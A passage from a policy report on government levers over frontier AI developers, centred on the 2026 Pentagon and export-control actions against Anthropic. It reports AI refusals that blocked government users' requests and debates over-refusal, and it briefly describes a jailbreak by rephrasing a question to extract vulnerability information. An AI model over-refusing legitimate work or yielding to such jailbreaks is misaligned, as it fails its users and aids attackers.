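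The Chinese government restricted an important source of private funding in 2018 and cracked down on its technology companies in 2021. American auditing rules made it harder for Chinese companies to list in New York, so investors lost their usual way of selling their stakes. Even so, Wang thinks Biden's order accelerated the retreat. Although it would not bind anyone for another 17 months, many international firms split off their Chinese businesses or left in anticipation. This is evidence that a government can scare investors away before it forbids anything. However, these investors already had other reasons to leave China, and they could put their money into American AI companies instead.

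Since 2026 the effect of American law has been even harder to isolate, because Chinese restrictions may also keep American investors out of Moonshot. Chinese officials told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*, which cites Bloomberg. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus had angered critics in China, who saw it as handing valuable technology to a rival.

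The Chinese state replaced some of the lost money. Wang reports that state-owned capital provided 82% of new contributions to venture funds in 2024. Early in 2025, two ministries set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) aimed at young companies. Chinese developers are still short of money by American standards. China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026), a summary of an opinion article, calls funding a major obstacle for them, but also describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as approaching the best American systems. The limits probably made funding scarcer and more dependent on the state, but they did not stop Chinese companies from training strong models.

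### State shareholdings

A government can also become a shareholder and negotiate for a say in the company's decisions. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy nearly 10% of the chip maker Intel. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* gives the price as $8.9 billion. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) gives $11.1 billion, which includes $2.2 billion in grants Intel had already received. The stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder but gave it no seat on the board.

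The government has more control over US Steel, where it holds a "golden share", a special share that carries a veto over decisions such as plant closures. It obtained this share in 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel needed clearance from CFIUS to buy US Steel. A golden share in an AI developer could, in principle, carry a veto over large training runs. But the government could offer Nippon Steel clearance, and it would need something else to offer a developer that has no foreign buyer.

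OpenAI has voluntarily offered the government a stake. Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry* reports that Altman pitched the idea to the administration in 2025. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that by July 2026 the two sides were discussing 5%, then worth nearly $43 billion, but that the talks were at an early stage and the government had confirmed nothing. Altman wants every major American developer to contribute the same share to a public fund. SAN says this would probably require an act of Congress.

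A 5% stake would give officials little power to slow OpenAI down. Thubron reports that critics worry the government would become both shareholder and regulator.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed transferring half the equity of the top AI companies to a public fund. Owners would certainly challenge this in court. If judges treated the transfer as a taking of private property, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.4 trillion at their November 2026 valuations.

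### Which powers can be used to slow AI as such?

Of the existing laws, only the outbound limits let officials cut off investment in order to hold back AI development, and they apply only to China and the other listed countries. Officials could try to use screening or competition law for the same purpose at home and publicly give a different reason, but that would be risky. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation appeared contrived. The risk is lowest with CFIUS, where judges can't review the president's finding.

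Congress could pass a domestic version of the outbound law. It might, for example, forbid anyone to invest in a company that trains models above a certain size without a licence. Courts usually defer to Congress on economic regulation, and a ban on future investment would leave existing shares with their owners. Developers would probably argue that training a model is a form of speech, and it is hard to predict how judges would respond.

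| Power | Who decides, and how fast | What it can stop | Can officials use it to slow AI as such? | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-investment screening | CFIUS and the president, in about 105 days | Foreign control, or a foreign stake with influence or technical access | No, the foreign investor must pose a security risk | Did the investor see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to reply? |
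| Competition law | The FTC or Justice Department, then a judge, in months or years | A merger or a stake | No, the deal must harm competition | Is the deal likely to lessen competition substantially? |
| Emergency powers | The president, in a day | Dealings in property with a foreign interest | No, the threat must come largely from abroad | Is there a foreign interest, and does the order restrict information? |
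| Outbound limits | Congress and the Treasury, in a year or more for new rules | American investment in Chinese AI developers, and later in those of five other countries | Yes, but only in those countries | Does the act cover the deal, and did the Treasury make its rule properly? |
| State shareholding | The government and the company, in weeks or months | Whatever the agreement lets the government veto | Yes, if the company agrees | Did Congress authorise the purchase? |
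| A new law on domestic investment | Congress, in months or years | Any investment the law names | Yes | Does the law take property without payment, or restrict speech? |

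## What happened when the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026?

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, both times without using investment law. In February and March it acted as a customer, cutting Anthropic off over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models. In June it acted as an export regulator, and Anthropic took its two newest models offline.

### The dispute over military use

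American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, most of which neither side disputed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, about as much as Anthropic earned in a single day in the third quarter of 2026.

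Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on killing without human supervision and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but objected to a supplier having any veto over the military. In January he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for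 AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

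### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of at most $10,000. In March 2020 President Trump used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators.

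Another part of the act lets officials demand information from industry. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and report the results of their safety tests. The imaginary training run described earlier would have been just large enough to be covered. Biden issued the order without a new statute, and Trump revoked it without one on his first day back in office in January 2025.

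It is doubtful whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. If the Pentagon had wanted a version of Claude with different training, Anthropic could also have argued that it did not sell such a product. No court had to decide, because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

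The act is also poorly suited to restraining developers, because Congress wrote it to increase production. It lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities, so a president could conceivably direct chips away from a developer, but would have to show that national defence required it.

### A ban on social media, then two formal designations

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, Trump posted an instruction telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

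Hegseth's last sentence came closer than anything else the government did in 2026 to stopping Anthropic from training models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing and also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. But no statute allowed the order, as the government's lawyers later conceded in court.

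A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that excludes a supplier from specified federal systems and contract work. The Pentagon issued two, both dated 3 March. The first was based on Section 3252, a 2010 provision that Congress passed because it feared sabotage of sensitive military computer systems. The second was based on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the legal blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. Neither law gives the Pentagon authority over what a supplier sells to ordinary customers.

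Anthropic had to fight the designations in separate courts. A company excluded under the 2018 act can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March and sued in California the same day over the two social media orders and the designation under the 2010 law.

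### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

The California case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the orders and the designation challenged in that case. Her ruling took effect a week later, so the government-wide ban lasted about five weeks. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means.

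In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in the announcements, and the Pentagon's justification cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had known about the two restrictions for years without calling them a security risk.

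Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice of the evidence and no chance to respond before the ban. She relied partly on the Ralls ruling, which had required similar protections for foreign investors.

The designation failed under the 2010 law as well. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin thought this covered secret tampering and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but his letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The Pentagon's intelligence chief should have assessed the risk, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, did it instead.

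The whole justification was four pages long, and Michael wrote it after Hegseth had announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contest this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide harmful changes in a future version, although the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. Michael further weakened his case the day after the designation, when he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

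Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump exceeded his powers by telling all agencies to stop using a product, because the company had offered too little legal support for it. A president who gave the same instruction quietly, for a reason unrelated to anyone's speech, might therefore win in court.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the government

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. In the order, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal during the contract dispute. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed the financial harm to one company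 against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then challenged that decision too, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

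On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The wording of the 2018 act helped the government because it covers what "any person" might do to a system and does not mention an adversary. The National Law Review reports that the court read the act to mean a supplier can pose a risk without hostile intent if it may limit functions the government considers necessary.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two sides had also argued over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might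 "fail to engage".

The majority also saw no retaliation. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's opinions on AI policy. It thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to reach an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, quotes her at greater length.

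The judges disagreed about the facts as well as the law. Lin found that the best-known refusals came from a health agency's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. She also found that only the contract, not any technical barrier, limited what the Pentagon could do with its own version. The majority's worry has some force even if everyone acts in good faith, because a model trained to avoid one task may also refuse a similar one, and nobody can rule that out by inspecting its parameters. But that is true of every developer's models. The Pentagon could also have avoided the problem by buying from another company, so it needed the designation mainly to keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

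On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and defence contract work. Other agencies may use it, and defence contractors may use it for work unrelated to their defence contracts.

### The June export control

The second action came on Friday 12 June, while the first was still in court. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by taking both models offline, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's citizenship. Companies that build Claude into their own products would have had to check their users as well.

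The Commerce Department controls most exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before anyone sends specified goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. Congress exempted decisions under the act from most ordinary court review. A developer could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the act, but it could not use many of the arguments that succeeded for Anthropic in California.

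Export law is hard to apply to AI models, though. People who use Claude over the internet receive its answers but not its parameters, and Commerce has generally treated using software on someone else's computers as a service, not an export. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 to control the parameters of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A ban on foreigners using a model goes further than that rule, so a developer would have a reasonable case that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

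The complaint that led to the order reportedly came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, whose researchers tested Fable after its release and found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, a trick known as a jailbreak. They took the finding to the White House, although some reports say they told Anthropic first.

Roytburg gives two explanations for Amazon's behaviour. Amazon's researchers may have been genuinely alarmed. Amazon could also gain from Anthropic's trouble, because it develops its own models and sells other companies' models that compete with Claude. Under either explanation, Amazon's large stake in Anthropic did not stop it from setting off a government action against the company. This complicates the earlier point that supplier-investors have strong reasons to keep a developer going.

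Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives backed much of this in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They regarded the capability as normal in any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, said companies use these models to find and fix flaws in their own software, so withdrawing them hurts defenders as well as attackers. He thought the government should have told Anthropic about the flaw and let the company fix it. He also complained that outsiders could not see how officials had reached their decision.

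Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the order. The dispute was still unresolved on 16 June. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, expected the two sides to settle within 48 hours and be in dispute again six weeks later. The order did not keep this line of models off the market for long, since Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, by September.

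In general, Commerce can lift a control entirely or grant a licence with conditions, so officials could require extra safeguards, or early access for government testers, before allowing a model back on sale. A developer losing money every day would find it hard to refuse, even if it expected to win in court eventually.

### The effect on sales, government use and training

Anthropic's known revenue losses from the Pentagon dispute are small. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). At the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, that is less than $680 million.

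Anthropic feared a much larger loss from the wider ban. It told the court that the ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". These were its own estimates, made in a lawsuit where it needed to show harm. But some harm had already occurred. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

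The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's growth proved the designation had not damaged its reputation. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the ban. Her objection is fair for the wider ban, but the Pentagon's second designation stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic could evidently lose the Pentagon as a customer and keep growing very fast.

The cost of the June order is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was roughly $11.5 billion, or $127 million a day. If the two withdrawn models brought in a fifth of that, which is only a guess, Anthropic lost about $25 million in revenue each day they were offline. It still made an operating profit that quarter. An order covering all its models could have cost it $127 million a day, and customers who switched to a rival might not have come back.

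The actions had more effect on the government's use of Anthropic's products. Eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury, issued final orders to stop using them, according to MeriTalk. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove it and claimed in mid-June to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere.

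Yet officials kept looking for ways to use Anthropic's newest technology. In April, Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House staff discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model, even though the latter is part of the Pentagon, which had supposedly banned the company.

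Neither action targeted training. No official limited how many chips Anthropic could buy, how large a model it could train or whom it could hire. Anthropic announced the new Mythos model less than six weeks after Trump's post, and released others in June, September and November. The export control could have slowed its research slightly if foreign employees had lost access to the newest models in their daily work. Only Hegseth's order to military contractors, which had no legal basis, threatened its computing supply.

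### Were investors deterred?

Anthropic raised more money after the government turned on it than in its whole history before that:

| Date in 2026 | Position in the dispute | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| February | Negotiations with the Pentagon | $30 billion |
| 28 May | California court has blocked the wider ban, but the Pentagon's exclusion stands | $65 billion |
| 19 November | D.C. Circuit has upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing | $107.3 billion in share sales at the listing |

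Some worried investors contacted Anthropic about the ban in March, and the company later warned in its prospectus that official hostility could damage its relations with customers and partners. But instead of leaving, several investors, including Omidyar Network, were among those who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This fits the earlier suspicion that people who have invested in AI may spend money to prevent a shutdown.

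Anthropic's fundraising suggests that government hostility does not always frighten investors away. It is much weaker evidence of how they would react to a serious attempt to stop frontier AI, such as a law against training large models. The Pentagon directly threatened less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, a judge suspended the wider ban within weeks, and the June order covered two models, so an investor could reasonably expect the company to survive.

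Anthropic's growth also makes it hard to see any effect the government had. Its revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, and almost any company growing that fast could find investors. In the simple valuation formula used earlier, a 1% yearly chance of a shutdown lowers a company's value by about 11%. If investors applied that discount in May, Anthropic would have been worth nearly $1.1 trillion without it, compared with the $965 billion they agreed on. Outsiders could have failed to notice that loss of about $120 billion.

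A better test would compare Anthropic with a similar developer that had no quarrel with the government, and OpenAI is the closest candidate. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and investors promised it $122 billion a month later. In the autumn, however, OpenAI had to lower its fundraising target while buyers competed for Anthropic's shares. The two companies differed in too many other ways for this comparison to reveal much about the government's influence. Anthropic also had no public share price when the government acted. Now that it is listed, its share price will show investors' reaction to any new order within minutes, and economists can compare that reaction with the movement of other technology shares that day.

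### The same power can loosen safeguards

In both cases officials quickly changed who could use a finished product. Trump's instruction reached agencies within hours, and the Commerce order took two models away from everyone. The courts were slower. Lin took about four weeks to block the first ban and almost six months to reach a final decision. A government that wanted to delay a release by only a few weeks might therefore succeed even with an order that later proved illegal.

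The two actions pushed Anthropic in opposite directions. The Pentagon wanted it to remove restrictions on what Claude would do for the military, while the Commerce Department acted because users could get around Fable's restrictions too easily. This is not necessarily hypocrisy, because different officials had different worries. But it means that people who want a government strong enough to restrain dangerous AI cannot assume it will use its power that way.

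The Pentagon's demand applied to the whole industry. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in criticising a rival. The September ruling strengthens the Pentagon's position with all of these companies. According to The National Law Review, it could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into a tool against American companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

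Anthropic could afford to refuse because it earned little from government agencies. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have to give up its safeguards to survive. For larger developers, the fear of sudden orders may matter more than any contract. Linthicum expects OpenAI to hesitate before releasing its next model, in case a similar order costs it billions in revenue. That fear could make developers more careful about selling models, but it gives them no reason to stop training new ones, which they can still use themselves.

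## What has cutting off capital achieved in other industries?

Governments have treated other industries more harshly than the US government treated Anthropic in 2026. China suddenly barred private tutoring companies from making a profit, and stopped what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history. American officials tried to cut gun dealers and payday lenders off from their banks. Federal law has kept most American banks from serving state-licensed cannabis shops and farms.

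### China bans profits from tutoring

By 2021, private tutoring in China was a $100 billion industry, according to Bloomberg News' *China's $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023). That July, the General Offices of the Communist Party of China's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021), which set rules for companies that taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education. Local authorities could not approve new ones, and existing ones had to register as non-profits. Tutoring companies could not list on a stock market or take foreign capital, even through the contracts that Chinese companies commonly use to get round limits on foreign ownership. Listed companies could not buy their assets. The rules banned lessons in school subjects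 at weekends and during school holidays.

*Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese education shares lost nearly 60% of their value on the day the policy was announced. The losers included New Oriental and TAL, two of the largest companies, according to *China Releases "Double Reduction" Policy in Education Sector* (2021), by the law firm WilmerHale. In the simple valuation formula used earlier, a 60% fall corresponds to a 12% chance of a shutdown every year. But these investors already knew the state would act, and their shares kept some value mainly because the companies had other things to sell.

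Most of the companies soon disappeared. In October 2022 China's education minister told the legislature that the number of academic tutoring companies with physical premises had fallen by 96%, from 124,000 to about 5,000, and the number online from 263 to 34 (Zou 2022, *Regulation on tutoring institutions to remain for all-around development*). Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that job advertisements from tutoring companies fell by 89% within four months, while registrations of new companies halved and closures tripled. They estimate in a summary of the same research, *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (2025), that more than three million job openings vanished in those four months. New Oriental alone laid off 60,000 people, according to *After School Tutoring Persists Despite "Double-Reduction" Policy*.

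The ban also hurt businesses that the government had meant to spare. Huang and colleagues found that arts and sports schools shrank, partly because the same owners often ran academic tutoring businesses. The minister, by contrast, said that capital had moved from academic tutoring into other kinds of classes.

Tutoring continued in secret. The minister admitted that some tutoring companies posed as housekeeping agencies, others taught pupils one-on-one in hotels and coffee shops, and some parents had tutors living in their homes. The Star's *China's education reforms were meant to lower costs* (2023) quotes a Shanghai mother who had paid about 20,000 yuan a year for her daughter's small classes until the learning centres collapsed. A private tutor then charged her nearly 2,000 yuan a week. Over fifty weeks, that is almost 100,000 yuan, about five times as much, although her daughter now had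 individual lessons every workday.

Researchers disagree about whether children had less tutoring overall. Liu and colleagues surveyed households and compared cities by how strictly they enforced the rules, which they judged from official documents and news articles. They found that the policy increased tutoring, spending on it, and the time parents spent helping with schoolwork. The poorest quarter of families bought no more tutoring, and their children's results got worse. The paper has not been peer reviewed. A different household survey found that fewer children had academic tutoring after the ban, while rich families paid for expensive underground lessons, according to Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024). Both findings could be right, because comparing strict and lax cities may miss a fall in all of them.

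So a determined state can scare off an industry's investors in a day and close nearly all its companies within about a year, but much of the activity can survive. The tutoring ban doesn't show what a shortage of capital alone would have done, because the companies lost their profits and weekend lessons at the same time.

### Ant Group loses its listing

China has also disciplined a company by suspending its stock-market listing. Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and in 2020 it also arranged huge numbers of loans that banks mostly funded. It planned to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, with trading to begin on 5 November. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of such loans themselves. The next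 day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant halted the Hong Kong listing.

Regulators then made Ant reorganise as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and in July regulators fined Ant about $1 billion. A share buyback that month valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its valuation in the planned 2020 listing. The new lending rules and a general slump in Chinese technology shares also contributed to the fall.

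Stopping the listing gave the state time to impose new rules on Ant, but Ant was profitable and could carry on without the $34 billion. In October 2025 it released its own AI model, Ling-1T, with a trillion parameters. American securities law gives officials no similar power to stop an honest listing.

### Operation Choke Point

American officials have tried to restrain legal businesses by pressuring their banks. In November 2012 lawyers at the Justice Department proposed Operation Choke Point, reasoning that banks fear lawsuits and regulators. Between February and August 2013 the department sent 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. It drew on a list of "high-risk" merchants that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published in 2011 as informal guidance. The list included sellers of guns, ammunition, tobacco and pornography, as well as escort services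 and online gambling. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, were among the main targets. The official purpose was to prevent fraud, and no new law barred banks from serving any of these businesses.

*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses confidential Federal Reserve data on large banks' loans to 5,670 companies in the affected trades between 2012 and 2016. It compares banks under pressure with banks that officials approached later or never. The banks under pressure cut the credit they offered these companies by 4.6%. They cut credit to small and medium-sized companies by almost 10% and made those companies' loans about two months shorter. There was no significant change for large companies.

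Most of the companies found new lenders among the banks that officials had not targeted, and borrowed on similar terms. Their total credit, profits and investment stayed about the same. Only small companies that already had heavy debts got somewhat less credit. Some large, profitable companies increased their credit, perhaps as insurance against losing another bank.

The study covers only loans of more than $1 million and leaves out payday lenders, so it can't show how the operation affected some of its main targets. Loan data also can't show what happens to a shop that loses its bank account or its ability to take card payments. Sachdeva and colleagues also say the result might have been different if officials had approached every bank. They cite Green and Vallee's study of the coal industry, in which companies could not fully replace the banks that withdrew and their operations suffered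 significantly.

The Wall Street Journal made Operation Choke Point public in August 2013. Members of Congress complained that the Justice Department was pressing banks to abandon lawful customers, and a House committee published a critical report in December 2014. Payday lenders sued the bank regulators. The FDIC's inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used its list of merchants to target banks, but bank executives had taken the list as a sign that they should avoid those merchants. The Justice Department ended the operation in August 2017, and a later head of the FDIC acknowledged that some of its employees had acted against the agency's policies. An article from the University of Rochester describes the operation's reliance on informal coercion and its limited reach as weaknesses. Officials had avoided the slow process of passing a law, so they had little to support the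 operation when it was challenged in lawsuits and hearings.

### Cannabis grows with few banks

Cannabis businesses have been short of capital for much longer. By July 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia allowed recreational cannabis for adults, and another 15 allowed only medical use. But most cannabis remains illegal under federal law, so a bank that handles money from its sale risks breaking federal money-laundering law. In April 2026 the Justice Department loosened the restrictions on state-licensed medical cannabis, though opponents have challenged the change in court. The main American stock exchanges also refuse to list companies that grow or sell cannabis in the United States, and many of the larger companies have listed in Canada instead.

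Since 2014 the Treasury has let banks serve cannabis businesses if the banks vet them and file reports on their transactions. The number of institutions filing reports that they served cannabis businesses rose from 54 in early 2014 to 799 in late 2023, according to CRB Monitor News (2024). GAO's *Cannabis Businesses Face Access Challenges* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, counts about 1,000 such banks and credit unions during 2024, or 11% of the national total. Some of them served only suppliers or law firms with cannabis clients. GAO found no bank that had been penalized solely for serving the industry, yet the risk of penalties has kept most banks away for more than a decade.

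The state-licensed cannabis industry still grew large. GAO cites an estimate that it supported about 425,000 jobs in 2024, and Highly Capitalized's *FinCEN Reveals Steady Banking Access for Cannabis Businesses Despite Persistent Federal Barriers* (2025) gives a forecast of $45 billion in revenue for 2025. The number of licensed businesses fell from 27,852 at the end of 2022 to 21,760 at the end of 2025. Lack of finance may have contributed, but GAO does not give a cause, and the trend varied widely between states.

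Scarce capital made cannabis businesses more expensive to run. In seven of GAO's eight discussion groups, owners and managers reported loans at more than 15% interest, when small businesses typically paid between 7% and 8%. Two participants paid $100,000 or more a year to keep a bank account. Some investors offered money on terms that could have let them take over the business. Visa and Mastercard forbid cannabis purchases, so many shops work largely in cash, which makes them a target for robbers. Yet of the 48 owners and managers who told GAO whether their business had a bank account, 43 said it did. Customers also kept paying, which mattered more to these businesses than whether a bank would lend.

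### How does frontier training compare?

The earlier cases resemble frontier AI in some ways and differ sharply in others:

| Industry | Smallest viable operation | Visibility | Demand | Could rivals abroad take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring in China | One teacher and a table | High for companies, very low for private tutors | Strong, and many parents paid more after the ban | Hardly, since children needed help with Chinese school exams |
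| Ant Group | A national payment and lending network | Very high | Strong, and it continued after the listing failed | Hardly, since regulators controlled access to the Chinese market |
| Choke Point trades | A single shop or website | High for licensed shops, lower for websites | Steady | Websites could, but gun shops could not |
| State-licensed cannabis | One shop or farm | High with a licence, low without one | Strong enough to support high costs | Not legally, since federal law bans imports |
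| Frontier training | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one run | High for data centres, lower for what runs inside them | Strong, with customers wanting more than developers can supply | Yes, over the internet |

The best reason to expect a ban on frontier training to work better than the tutoring ban is that training a frontier model costs far more than giving lessons. Dismissed teachers can keep tutoring informally, but if a state closed the large AI developers, few people could afford to continue frontier work on their own. As costs fall, however, informal developers could eventually match today's models, much as private tutors replaced the tutoring companies.

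Operation Choke Point is also a limited guide to AI because frontier developers need such enormous sums. A gun dealer who loses a $2 million loan can ask many other banks, but OpenAI would struggle to replace the three corporations that promised it $110 billion. Pressure on a few investors could therefore hurt OpenAI far more than pressure on a few banks hurt gun dealers. Frontier developers are also more exposed to a loss of funding than a cannabis shop, because their costs keep rising while a shop can stay the same size for years. Officials would still need a legal basis for pressuring investors, or they might face the same backlash that Operation Choke Point did.

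Expensive capital alone probably wouldn't stop a successful developer. Cannabis businesses pay roughly twice the usual interest rate. If the rate on the $42 billion of notes financing Anthropic's rented chips doubled from 9% to 18%, the extra interest would be about $3.8 billion a year, or 6% of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. That would be painful but affordable, if lenders would still offer that much money at any price.

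Governments could find frontier training more easily than underground tutoring, because it needs large data centres full of specialised chips. But while an inspector who enters a tutor's flat can see a lesson taking place, one who enters a data centre needs the operator's records to tell whether the machines are training a new model or serving customers.

Strong demand kept tutors and cannabis shops in business, and it would help AI developers too. Customers might tolerate a ban on training better than parents tolerated the loss of weekend classes, because they would keep the models they already have. But a foreign developer can sell them a better model without opening an office in their country, which a foreign cannabis farm can't legally do.

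China's results are hard to transfer to the United States because its government has so much power over companies. China's leaders could change the rules for an entire industry at once, and neither the tutoring companies nor Ant had a realistic chance of stopping them in court. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic persuaded a judge within weeks to block a much milder measure.

The standard of success also differs. A tutoring ban that closes 96% of the companies achieves most of its purpose. If a government wants to prevent anyone from developing a dangerous AI capability, a single developer that continues training could defeat the policy.

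## What could a government require of so few companies, and what would that achieve?

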